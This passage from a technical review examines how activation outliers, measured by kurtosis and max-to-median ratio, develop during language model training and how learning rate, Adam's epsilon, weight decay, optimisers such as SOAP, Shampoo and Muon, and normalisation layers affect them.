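Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the max-to-median ratio during the training of the nine Pythia models, each with 154 public checkpoints up to step 143,000. Using ten text sequences, they divided the largest absolute value in a layer's activation matrix by the median of the whole matrix. A single massive activation can therefore raise this ratio far more than it would raise the mean MMR over tokens.

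The ratio followed one of two patterns, depending on the layer's depth. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it rose quickly, peaked within about 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, it reached much higher values and was still growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the step number when training ended. In the 1-billion-parameter model, layers 1 to 3 and 16 peaked early, while layers 4 to 15 kept growing. The division was clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters.

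The same formula can describe both patterns:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x_t}\log(x_t) + K, \qquad x_t = \gamma t + t_0$$

Here $t$ is the training step, $A$ sets the height of the curve, $\gamma$ and $t_0$ stretch and shift the time axis, and $K$ is the level that the ratio approaches in the long run. The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly and then more slowly, and the exponential factor eventually lowers it again, sooner when $\lambda$ is large. Each layer of each model has its own five parameters.

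Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda x_t \log(x_t) = 1$, so the peak occurs at

$$t_{\text{peak}} = \frac{e^{W(1/\lambda)} - t_0}{\gamma},$$

where $W$ is the Lambert W function, which solves $we^w = z$ for $w$. For example, take the invented values $\gamma = 1/10{,}000$ and $t_0 = 1$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the ratio peaks near step 47,000, and by step 143,000 its height above $K$ is 60% of what it was at the peak. If $\lambda = 0.01$, the peak comes near step 285,000. A run of 143,000 steps would then show only the rise.

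The formula fits well, with an average $R^2$ of 0.984 over 188 layers, so it accounts for about 98% of the variation in a typical layer's ratio over training. However, a curve with five parameters should fit most smooth trajectories with one bend, and a simpler formula with three parameters had an average $R^2$ above 0.9 in seven of the nine model sizes. The results are good evidence that the trajectories are smooth and regular, but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

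Extrapolation is riskier because Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues required $\lambda$ to be positive when fitting, which guarantees that every curve eventually turns down. For the middle layers, the predicted decline comes after the end of training, so the data can't confirm it. They also write that the ratio in these layers would keep rising if training continued, but under their formula the rise could only be temporary.

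They then tried to predict the five parameters from features of a model's design, such as its depth, width and number of attention heads. On held-out layers, the best predictions reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 for $K$ and 0.66 for $\lambda$, but only 0.06 for $\gamma$. Since $\gamma$ strongly affects when the peak comes, the timing of the peak is hard to predict from a model's design. Even the result for $K$ comes from only nine models with similar designs, so the 188 layers are far from independent tests.

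Other studies disagree about which layers have the worst outliers. Sun and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama and Qwen models, also found massive activations only in intermediate layers. In their 1.2-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis near the start of the network, while Dong and colleagues found large magnitudes and high kurtosis concentrated in roughly the last four layers. Some of the disagreement probably comes from using different statistics, since raw magnitudes tend to grow with depth and this growth does not affect kurtosis or MMR. Dong and colleagues also measured activations at individual operations inside the blocks.

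### The ratio can rise while the outlier shrinks

MMR depends on the median activation as well as the maximum, and both change during training. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tracked the two separately in a 51-million-parameter model they trained for 40,000 steps. They measured the token that attracts the most surplus attention, usually the first. In layer 5, the ratio climbed steadily to about 400. The largest channel's magnitude peaked near step 20,000 and then fell, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell proportionally faster.

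In this run, the outlier's magnitude fell while its MMR rose. The lower magnitude made overflow less likely, but the higher MMR made large rounding errors more likely.

The decline is partly caused by weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. McClendon and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept growing without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual schedule, which lowers the learning rate over time. The largest channel was noisier, and levelled off instead of falling when the learning rate was constant.

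They also trained models with four strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay made the largest channel peak earlier and at a lower height. The height was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{wd}}}$, where $\lambda_{\text{wd}}$ is the decay strength, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. With no weight decay, they saw no peak during the run.

McClendon and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between training, which increases the weights that write to the large channel, and weight decay, which shrinks them. Growth stops when the two effects are equal. This can't fully explain the decline that follows, because at the usual decay strength those weights kept growing, from a combined length of 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation they produced shrank. The researchers do not know what caused this mismatch.

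Magnitude does not peak at the same training step in every model. If weight decay changes along with an intervention, comparing two models at the same step may measure one before its peak and the other after.

### The same channels stay large, but their dominance grows

Early in training, the largest values move from channel to channel. In Dong and colleagues' runs in NVFP4, the 4-bit format, they kept moving between about steps 400 and 5,400, and had settled into a small set of fixed channels by step 15,000. During the early period, activation kurtosis spiked repeatedly in a Qwen3 model, and less often but more sharply in a model with gated linear attention. The largest magnitudes started high and erratic, then levelled off or declined.

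McClendon and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary 16-bit training. In their small model, the largest channel was channel 221, then 308, then 207, which remained the largest from about step 5,000. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that were largest at the end had held the top three places since about step 4,000. Three versions of that model, trained from different random seeds, shared no top-three channels.

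A comparison of two runs should match channels by rank rather than by index. If channel 207 is an outlier in one model but small in another, the second model's outlier may be in a different channel. A study that follows only the final outlier channels back through training can also miss channels that were large at the beginning.

Kurtosis and MMR can develop differently even after it is settled which channels are large. In Pythia-410m, MMR had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. But between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three channels' share of the measured token's energy grew from 55% to 99%, as channels of intermediate size shrank. If the three channels had equal shares and the remaining energy was spread thinly over the other channels, that token's uncentred kurtosis would rise from about 103 to 335. MMR would barely change, because it compares only the largest and median channels,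 and their ratio needn't change much when the intermediate channels shrink.

### Kurtosis as an early warning

If kurtosis normally follows a smooth curve, a departure from the curve might warn of trouble. Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such warnings in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* while training models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. FP8 makes training faster but covers a narrower range of values than the usual 16-bit format, so large outliers can make training diverge, meaning that the loss rises sharply and the model stops learning.

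They averaged kurtosis over tokens for the query, key and value vectors, which each attention block computes from its input. (Their published formula divides by the variance of the squared values, which would make the result fall towards 1 as outliers grew. This is presumably a misprint, since they describe the measure as the one He and colleagues used and say that outliers increase it.)

In healthy runs, kurtosis grew more and more slowly, much like the ratio in Pythia's middle layers. In a run that later failed, kurtosis departed from this pattern after about 3 billion tokens. The size of the gradients, a common warning sign, began to spike consistently only at 12 billion tokens, about 9 billion later, and the loss diverged at about 15 billion.

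That is a useful lead, and recording kurtosis takes little compute. But the published example compares only one failed run with one successful run, and the researchers identified the warning after they knew the outcome. They give no threshold for raising an alarm and don't report how many healthy runs strayed from the usual curve, so the false alarm rate is unknown. A 1.5-billion-parameter model with their modified architecture trained on 420 billion tokens with low kurtosis and no divergence, which fits the idea but is a weak test of it. The warning also came from the kurtosis of the query, key and value vectors, and kurtosis in the residual stream might not provide the same early warning.

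### When a short run is too short

In the same experiments, Llama-style models trained with FP8 attention diverged after 0.7 billion tokens at 390 million parameters, 1.1 billion tokens at 1.5 billion parameters, and 6.6 billion tokens at 8 billion parameters. A 5-billion-token test of the largest model would have ended too early to detect the divergence.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to diverge later. But their larger models also had lower learning rates and bigger batches, so size might not be the cause. Going by the batch sizes they list, the smallest model diverged after about 1,300 steps and the middle one after about 1,050, so counted in steps, the smaller of the two diverged later.

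Another model, a version of the OP design with part of its attention normalisation frozen, diverged only when its learning rate began to fall, at about 42 billion of a planned 52 billion tokens. A run stopped at 40 billion tokens would not have shown the failure. During the final phase, kurtosis rose most in the later layers.

It also matters whether one measures training in steps or tokens. The small models in He et al. trained for 80,000 steps of only 4,096 tokens each, or about 0.33 billion tokens in total. Pythia models process about two million tokens per step, so they reach that total in under 160 steps. "Early in training" could therefore mean very different things in the two studies, and anyone claiming that an intervention prevents outliers should report both steps and tokens.

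### Peak, final value or average?

Published curves of activation kurtosis rarely include enough numbers to compare different summaries. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) gives three points on one trajectory, though for the excess kurtosis of weights, which is calculated the same way as for activations. The weights' excess kurtosis rose from 1.2 to a peak of 27.9 near step 87,000, then fell to 3.3 by step 143,000.

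The table shows how the summaries would differ if the run had stopped at the peak. Each average is the area under the curve divided by the number of steps, with the 1.2 placed at step 0 and straight lines connecting the three points.

| End of run | Peak | Final value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 87,000 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 14.6 |
| Step 143,000 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 15.0 |

The final value falls by 88% when the run continues from step 87,000 to step 143,000, while the peak stays the same and the average hardly changes. An intervention that did nothing could therefore appear to reduce kurtosis more than eightfold if it were tested for 143,000 steps against a baseline that stopped at step 87,000. The average is approximate, because the study measured 16 checkpoints and the true curve probably bends between the three points used here.

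The final value is the right one to use when quantising or interpreting a finished model, since earlier checkpoints no longer matter. He et al. used it when they compared kurtosis with the damage from quantising trained models. The peak is more relevant to low-precision training, because a brief spike can ruin a run before kurtosis falls.

Peak values can vary widely between training runs, however. When He and colleagues trained models from three random seeds, peak kurtosis averaged 131.8 in a standard design, with a standard deviation of 21.2, and 64.0 in one modified design, with a standard deviation of 49.5. A single run of each would therefore not reliably show which design tends to have the lower peak. The measured peak also depends on how often researchers take measurements. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues analysed at least 37 checkpoints per model, roughly one every 4,000 steps, which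 is enough to show a smooth trend but could miss the short spikes that Dong and colleagues saw.

An average over training is less sensitive to one odd checkpoint, but a high peak can still dominate it. If kurtosis is 600 for a tenth of training and 2 for the rest, the arithmetic mean is about 62, which is far from both values. The geometric mean is about 3.5, which is closer to the usual value of 2 but makes the period at 600 easy to overlook.

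Averaging over layers first can also hide changes. In Pythia-1B, the ratio falls in a few outer layers while it rises in the middle ones, so part of the change cancels out. When layers peak at different times, the average curve also peaks lower than the individual layers typically do.

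## How do the learning rate and the choice of optimiser affect them?

Outliers are more severe at higher learning rates in nearly every experiment that has varied the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, tends to produce higher kurtosis than optimisers that don't scale each weight's update separately. But the evidence on optimisers is less consistent, and two careful studies reach opposite conclusions about the Shampoo optimiser.

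### The learning rate

An optimiser computes how to change the weights after each batch of training data, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales that change. Most training schedules raise $\eta$ to a peak early on and then lower it. When He and colleagues lowered the peak from 0.001 to 0.0003 in their 130-million-parameter models, channel-RMS kurtosis fell with every type of normalisation layer they tried. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, a smaller reduction, from 0.001 to 0.0006, also lowered kurtosis. Neither change slowed training.

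Vlassis and colleagues found the same trend with MMR when they trained a 760-million-parameter model with six optimisers (AdamW, Muon, PSGD, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP) at several learning rates. The ratio rose with the learning rate for all six. These optimisers calculate their updates in very different ways, which suggests that large steps contribute to outliers whatever the optimiser.

Lowering the learning rate can have drawbacks, however. He et al. also trained 125-million-parameter models in three designs: a standard transformer, one with a learned gate in its attention blocks, and their OP design. The table shows kurtosis at the end of training, averaged over layers. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above, except that the last row returns Adam's $\epsilon$ to its default.

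| Training settings | Standard | Gated attention | OP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Dropout removed | 46.7 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| Peak learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 28.8 | 12.0 |
| $\epsilon$ raised from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 43.6 | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| SOAP in place of AdamW | 5.1 | 16.7 | 1.2 |

The higher learning rate improved perplexity in all three designs but increased kurtosis in two of them, so choosing settings by perplexity alone would have led to more outliers in those two. Removing dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training, increased kurtosis more than raising the learning rate did. Kurtosis nearly doubled in the standard and OP designs and rose more than sixfold in the gated one. The table has no error estimates for kurtosis, so the smaller differences may be noise.

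### Adam's ε

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, $m$, and of its squared gradient, $v$. It then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives each weight its own effective learning rate, so a weight with tiny gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but a larger value also limits this rescaling. For example, if two weights have steady gradients of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$, both move by about $\eta$ at each step when $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. When $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the first moves by $0.91\eta$ and the second by $0.01\eta$.

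He and colleagues found that in models with 130 million parameters, each increase in $\epsilon$ between $10^{-6}$ and $3\times10^{-4}$ lowered kurtosis, averaged over three random seeds. Changes below $10^{-6}$ made less difference. Training speed was about the same for all values under $3\times10^{-4}$.

Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ improved perplexity in all three 125-million-parameter designs. In the standard 7-billion-parameter model, the same increase reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but made training much slower, possibly because $\epsilon$ only matters relative to $\sqrt{v}$. If individual weights have smaller gradients in the larger model, the same $\epsilon$ reduces the updates to far more of them.

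### Why larger steps can raise kurtosis

He and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate by calculating how a single training step changes kurtosis. Let $q_j = s_j^2$ be the mean squared value of channel $j$. Channel-RMS kurtosis is $m_4/m_2^2$, where $m_2$ is the average of $q_j$ over channels and $m_4$ is the average of $q_j^2$.

A training step changes the activation matrix from $\mathbf{X}$ to $\mathbf{X}+\Delta$. Squaring the new values and averaging over tokens gives

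$$q_j \;\to\; q_j + 2a_j + b_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_\alpha X_{\alpha,j}\Delta_{\alpha,j}, \qquad b_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_\alpha \Delta_{\alpha,j}^2.$$

Here $a_j$ measures whether the update pushes the channel further in the direction it already points, and $b_j$ is the size of the update itself. Squaring again gives the change in $q_j^2$:

$$\underbrace{4q_j a_j}_{\text{order }\eta} \;+\; \underbrace{2q_j b_j + 4a_j^2}_{\text{order }\eta^2} \;+\; \underbrace{4a_jb_j}_{\text{order }\eta^3} \;+\; \underbrace{b_j^2}_{\text{order }\eta^4}.$$

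The update $\Delta$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate $\eta$, so the linear term scales with $\eta$ and the quadratic term with $\eta^2$. The linear term can be positive or negative and may average out over many steps, but the quadratic term can't be negative, so it accumulates. Cutting the learning rate to 30% of its value cuts the quadratic term to 9%.

This can create outliers even if nothing favours any particular channel. Suppose all channels start at the same size, and each one randomly grows or shrinks by 1% at every step. The linear terms cancel on average, but after 1,000 steps kurtosis would rise from 1 to about 1.5 because some channels would have grown more often than others. With changes of 0.3%, it would reach only about 1.04.

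Updates also increase $m_2$, which is in the denominator, so a positive quadratic term isn't enough to raise kurtosis. For example, 767 channels of size 1 and one of size 20 have a kurtosis of 91. Adding 1 to every channel's mean square raises $m_4$ from 209 to 213 but lowers kurtosis to 34. Kurtosis rises only if the updates add more to channels that are already large, or affect some channels much more than others.

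To test the explanation, He and colleagues added up the terms over the course of training in several 130-million-parameter models. They turned off momentum, the averaging of gradients in $m$, to separate the contributions of individual steps. The quadratic term accounted for most of the growth in $m_4$ in the standard model. Lowering the learning rate, raising $\epsilon$ and switching to SOAP each reduced it. In the OP model the quadratic term was also fairly large, but a negative linear term and strong growth in $m_2$ offset it, so kurtosis rose less.

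With momentum at its usual setting of 0.9, however, the linear term dominated in the standard model. The mechanism may still be the same, because momentum spreads each gradient's effect over roughly ten steps, which changes how the calculation divides the same growth between the linear and quadratic terms. If a value goes from 1 to 2 in one step, its square rises by 3, of which 2 is linear and 1 is quadratic. If the value rises by the same amount in ten equal steps, 2.9 is linear and 0.1 is quadratic.

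A steady push towards larger channels would also appear as a linear term, so we can't use the calculation to distinguish the two explanations in ordinary training, which nearly always uses momentum. In their main text, He and colleagues call the higher-order terms the key driver of rising kurtosis, but their appendix supports this only for runs without momentum.

### Optimisers that do not scale each weight separately

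Adam is called a diagonal optimiser because it rescales each entry of a weight matrix separately. AdaFactor, which stores a compressed version of $v$ to save memory, is also diagonal. Rescaling entries separately makes the coordinate axes special, since running Adam in a rotated coordinate system would generally produce different updates. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam causes outliers to line up with single channels.

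Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the same learning rate to every weight, so it has no preferred axes. Several newer optimisers do rescale the gradient, but along directions that they find in the gradient matrix itself:

- Shampoo keeps running averages $L$ of $GG^\top$ and $R$ of $G^\top G$, where $G$ is the gradient matrix, and uses an update such as $L^{-1/4}MR^{-1/4}$, where $M$ is the averaged gradient.
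- SOAP rotates the gradient into the coordinate system given by the eigenvectors of Shampoo's matrices, applies Adam there and rotates the result back.
- Muon replaces the averaged gradient with a matrix that has nearly the same singular directions but singular values all close to 1. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors along each of its main directions.)

He et al. compared AdamW and AdaFactor with rotated versions of both, using a standard 130-million-parameter design. The rotated AdamW is SOAP, and the rotated AdaFactor closely resembles Shampoo. Both rotated optimisers greatly reduced kurtosis. All the models had the same normalisation layers and a peak learning rate of 0.001, about the highest that the rotated optimisers could tolerate. Models trained with the rotated optimisers also learned slightly faster per step, so slower training doesn't explain their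 lower kurtosis.

In the earlier table, switching from AdamW to SOAP at the same learning rate and $\epsilon$ lowered final kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 in the standard design and from 12.0 to 1.2 in the OP design. The reduction was smaller in the gated design, from 28.8 to 16.7, and AdamW with a larger $\epsilon$ did just as well there.

He et al. tested SGD on a much simpler network, a six-layer image classifier without attention. SGD and Adam reached similar training accuracy at similar speeds, but kurtosis was always higher with Adam, peaking at around 40 in individual layers. With SGD and normalisation layers, kurtosis fell during training. The outliers appeared only when the researchers first transformed the images to remove correlations between input values, so the outliers depend on the data as well as the optimiser.

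In He and colleagues' runs, channels were more strongly correlated under the rotated optimisers, including SOAP, than under AdamW and AdaFactor, so SOAP does not make channels independent. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) suggests that Adam concentrates shared variation in single channels while SOAP spreads it over many, which would fit this result. It also derives a bound under which the main quadratic contribution to kurtosis growth is no larger for SOAP than for a diagonal optimiser.

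The bound covers only the quadratic term, so it has the same limitation in runs with momentum. The paper also argues that Adam's updates tend to be concentrated along the axes, which is hard to accept for a single step. In the simplest version of Adam, with no averaging and no $\epsilon$, every weight moves by exactly $\eta$, so the update has no outlying entries. The concentration would have to build up as updates combine over many steps, which He and colleagues say current theory cannot predict.

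### Does Shampoo reduce outliers or increase them?

Vlassis and colleagues found that Shampoo produced the highest MMR of the six optimisers they tested, the opposite of what He and colleagues' results would suggest. Several differences between the studies might explain the discrepancy.

The two studies used different algorithms. He and colleagues ran AdaFactor in Shampoo's coordinate system, which is mathematically close to one version of Shampoo, and left the vocabulary dimension of the embeddings unrotated. Vlassis and colleagues called their optimiser Shampoo, a name that covers several variants. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) compared two of them, which raise their matrices to different powers, and found that they needed very different values of a stabilising constant, also written $\epsilon$. One variant performed worse than Muon at the default setting and better after tuning. These comparisons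 measured training performance rather than outliers, but they show how much an optimiser's ranking can depend on a setting that few people would think to report.

When tuning their optimisers, Vlassis and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each model size up to 760 million parameters. They tuned the other settings only on their smallest model, which had 50 million parameters, and reused them for the larger ones. If Shampoo's best settings change with model size, its 760-million-parameter model may have had poor ones. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) lists tuning budget, model scale, batch size and schedule among the factors that change optimiser rankings in general.

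The metrics also differ. He and colleagues reported channel-RMS kurtosis for the rotated optimisers, while Vlassis and colleagues averaged each token's MMR. The two metrics agreed closely in He and colleagues' AdamW-trained models, but they can diverge when large values are spread over many channels, and a rotated optimiser could well spread them this way.

The two studies also measured activations at different points in the network. Vlassis and colleagues used the input to the last linear layer before the head, the part that makes the final prediction, while He and colleagues used the residual stream. If that linear layer belongs to the last feed-forward block, its inputs are the outputs of a squared ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. Squaring turns a ratio of 20 into 400, and the zeros can make the median tiny, so the result would be weak evidence about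 outliers in the residual stream.

Vlassis and colleagues used the OLMo2 design, which normalises the query and key vectors in attention and places its other normalisation layers differently. Such changes can lower kurtosis under Adam, so another optimiser has less room to reduce it further.

The algorithm or metric seems more likely than the architecture to explain the apparent conflict. A less outlier-prone architecture could shrink Shampoo's advantage over Adam, but it isn't obvious why it would reverse it. A different algorithm or statistic could easily do so. Both groups trained models with SOAP, so it offers the most direct check. Measuring both statistics at every layer of SOAP, Shampoo and AdamW models with the same architecture would show whether the results really conflict.

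### Muon from scratch and Muon for fine-tuning

Muon had the lowest MMR in Vlassis and colleagues' comparison, which fits how evenly it spreads its updates across directions. *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?* (2025) measured this evenness by dividing an update's largest singular value by the average one. The ratio was close to 1 for Muon, between 2 and 3 for Shampoo-style optimisers and about 12 for Adam. Adam therefore makes much larger changes in a few directions than in the rest.

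This can't be the whole explanation, since it implies that Shampoo should fall well below Adam. He and colleagues found this for a stand-in for Shampoo, but Vlassis and colleagues did not find it for Shampoo itself. A large singular value also doesn't have to create an outlier channel. If its direction is spread evenly over all the channels, they all grow together and kurtosis stays low.

Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP2, an image encoder, and found large outliers in one of its feed-forward layers with both AdamW and Muon. This doesn't necessarily contradict the good result for Muon, because the model had already been through long training with AdamW. Muon would have had to remove existing outliers during a short period of further training, whereas in Vlassis and colleagues' experiments it only had to avoid creating them.

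Switching from Adam to Muon can cause problems of its own, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) traces to the different kinds of solution they favour. Chavan and colleagues also reported the largest absolute activation rather than MMR. Their result is a good reason not to expect Muon to repair an existing model, but it is weak evidence about models trained with Muon from the start.

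*Advancing Model Refinement* (Sander, Jalaian and Dasari, 2026) originally reported that models fine-tuned with Muon were more robust to 4-bit quantisation than models fine-tuned with Adam on six of eight benchmarks. A correction notice now explains that the training software had silently replaced both optimisers with AdamW, so the apparent benefit of Muon was a difference between two sets of AdamW runs. The paper also describes work by Park and colleagues (2025), who developed Outlier-Safe Pre-Training and found fewer outlier channels in models trained from scratch with Muon, in line with Vlassis and colleagues.

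Muon rarely updates every weight in a model described as "trained with Muon". It works only on matrices, and users typically train the embeddings and other parameters with Adam or AdamW. The embeddings write directly to the channels of the residual stream, so these diagonal optimisers can still influence individual channels in a Muon model.

### Schedule and batch size

The shape of the learning-rate schedule seems to matter mostly because it determines how long the rate stays high. He et al. compared their optimisers using a schedule that holds the learning rate at its peak for most of training and lowers it only in the last 20% of steps. They note that this schedule increases kurtosis with AdamW and AdaFactor, as their other results would suggest.

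Choosing a learning rate schedule by its effect on kurtosis alone would be a mistake. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, found that keeping the learning rate higher reduced the damage from quantisation, the opposite of what its effect on kurtosis would suggest. They measured that damage directly and did not track outliers.

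There is less evidence on batch size. He and colleagues trained models on 1 billion tokens with several batch sizes. At every size, kurtosis became high with AdamW and AdaFactor and stayed low with SOAP and the rotated version of AdaFactor. The advantage of the rotated optimisers therefore doesn't depend on one batch size, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because larger batches also meant fewer updates.

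A larger batch also makes Adam's running averages cover more data. Xu points out that an average with decay rate $\beta$ covers about $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, however many tokens each step contains. For squared gradients, He et al. usually use a rate of 0.999, which covers about 1,000 steps. At 128 tokens per sequence, those steps contain about 4 million tokens with a batch of 32 sequences and over 500 million with a batch of 4,096. A test that isolates the effect of batch size would have to adjust $\beta$ as well as the learning rate and the number of steps.

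### Weight decay

Weight decay can shrink the largest activations without necessarily making them less unusual. In McClendon and colleagues' run with the usual decay, the largest channel's ratio to the median kept rising after its magnitude had started to fall.

*Quantizable Transformers* (2023) contains an even clearer case. Weight decay usually leaves out the learned scales in normalisation layers. When the researchers applied it to those scales in OPT-125m, a small language model, the results were:

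| | Without decay on the scales | With decay on the scales |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 339.6 ± 47.2 | 87.7 ± 31.9 |
| Average kurtosis | 1,777 ± 444 | 2,080 ± 1,460 |

The largest activation fell by about three quarters, but kurtosis didn't fall, and its spread is too wide to conclude that it rose. This would happen if the ordinary activations shrank along with the largest ones. Reporting only the maximum would have made this look like a large reduction in outliers.

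These kurtosis values also can't be compared with those of He and colleagues. OPT-125m has a width of 768, so neither channel-RMS nor per-token kurtosis could reach 1,777. The calculation must have pooled values from many tokens. He and colleagues trained the same kind of model with that paper's default settings and reported a kurtosis of 25.6.

Larger models provide some evidence that training settings matter. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that outlier channels depend on training conditions and are not an inevitable result of scale. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues cite that work as showing that weight decay can control large activation outliers.

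Chavan and colleagues designed a form of weight decay aimed specifically at outliers. Their method, Selective Spectral Decay (S2D), builds on the fact that a weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ can lengthen a vector by at most its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$:

$$\lVert\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}\rVert \le \sigma_{\max}\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert.$$

A layer with moderate inputs therefore needs a large $\sigma_{\max}$ to produce a very large output. Ordinary weight decay adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, which shrinks every singular value by the same percentage. S2D uses $\frac{\lambda}{p+1}\sum_i\sigma_i^{p+1}$ with $p = 2$, which shrinks a singular value of 10 by a percentage ten times as large as for a value of 1.

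S2D also leaves most of the network unpenalised. For each layer, it finds the largest activation and calculates how much of it comes from the top few singular directions. It applies the penalty only if three or fewer directions account for at least 95% of it, and only to those directions. Since finding singular values takes a lot of computation, it recalculates them once every 100 steps.

Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP2 for ten passes through a set of labelled images, with and without S2D. In two feed-forward layers, they found:

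| Layer | Method | Largest activation | Largest singular value | Share of the largest activation from the top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | AdamW | 176.4 | 10.4 | 91% |
| 5 | AdamW with S2D | 59.7 | 3.2 | 46% |
| 9 | AdamW | 1,166.2 | 7.9 | 77% |
| 9 | AdamW with S2D | 614.7 | 3.9 | 9% |

The largest activation and the largest singular value both shrank by a factor of about 3 in layer 5 and about 2 in layer 9, as expected if the top singular direction had been producing most of the outlier. Full-precision accuracy hardly changed.

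However, the link is weaker in other models. In layer 9 of the original SigLIP, the largest singular value was 7.59, but the top three directions accounted for only 14% of the largest activation. In layer 5, the largest singular value was only 4.86, but the top three directions accounted for 89%. A large singular value makes a large output possible, but whether that output is concentrated in one channel depends on which way the direction points. The S2D results give maximum activations without the median, so they don't show how much of the improvement would remain in MMR.

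## How do normalisation layers and residual connections affect them?

Most current language models have a normalisation layer before each attention and feed-forward block, a layout called pre-norm, and add each block's output to the residual stream. Models with this layout develop severe outliers when trained with Adam. Researchers have greatly reduced the outliers by removing either the normalisation layers or the residual connections. But a model needs other changes to train well without these parts, and some of those changes lower kurtosis by themselves.

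### Kurtosis and the similarity between tokens

He et al. relate channel-RMS kurtosis to input correlation, the similarity between different tokens' activation vectors. The relation is an exact identity for any activation matrix, so it holds throughout training.

It compares two tables of inner products. The $d \times d$ matrix $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}$ compares every channel with every other channel, and the $n \times n$ matrix $\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top$ compares every token with every other token. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it stays the same when the first matrix in a product moves to the end. Therefore

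$$\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}) = \mathrm{tr}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top\,\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top).$$

For a symmetric matrix, the trace of its square is the sum of its squared entries, so the two tables have the same sum of squares. The $j$-th diagonal entry of $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X}$ is $n s_j^2$, where $s_j$ is the RMS of channel $j$. If we scale the activations to a mean square of 1, which doesn't affect kurtosis, the squares of these diagonal entries add up to $n^2 d$ times the kurtosis. This gives

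$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{X}) + \sum_{i\neq j}(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X})_{ij}^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

The left side contains the kurtosis and the correlations between different channels. The right side contains the inner products between tokens, including each token with itself.

Take two tokens that both equal (1, 1):

$$\mathbf{X} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X} = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}^\top = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

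The kurtosis is 1 because both channels have the same size, and $n^2d = 8$, so the kurtosis term is 8. The two off-diagonal entries add another 8. The right side is four squares of 2, or 16, as it should be. The table adds two other pairs of tokens with the same mean square:

| First token | Second token | Kurtosis | Kurtosis term | Channel correlations | Token inner products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
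| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| (√2, 0) | (√2, 0) | 2 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

In general, the right side is $nd^2$ when the token vectors are orthogonal and equally long, and $n^2d^2$ when they are all identical, a condition called rank collapse. As tokens become more similar, the left side must also grow. The growth can come from the kurtosis, as in the last row, or from the correlations between channels, as in the row above it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their argument from similar tokens to high kurtosis is therefore not a proof.

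The identity does prove something in the other direction. The channel correlations are squared, so they can't be negative, and dropping them gives

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(\mathbf{X}) \le d\,r^2,$$

where $r^2$ is the average of $(\mathbf{x}_\alpha\cdot\mathbf{x}_\beta/d)^2$ over all pairs of tokens. With many tokens of equal length, $r$ is roughly the root-mean-square cosine similarity between them. At a width of 2,048, kurtosis can reach 1,000 only if $r$ is at least 0.70. So dissimilar tokens rule out high kurtosis, while similar tokens only make it possible.

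Very unequal token lengths are an exception. In the earlier example with one spike of 1,000 among a thousand tokens, the inner product of the spiked token with itself accounts for nearly all of the kurtosis of 246.

### How much kurtosis does similarity explain?

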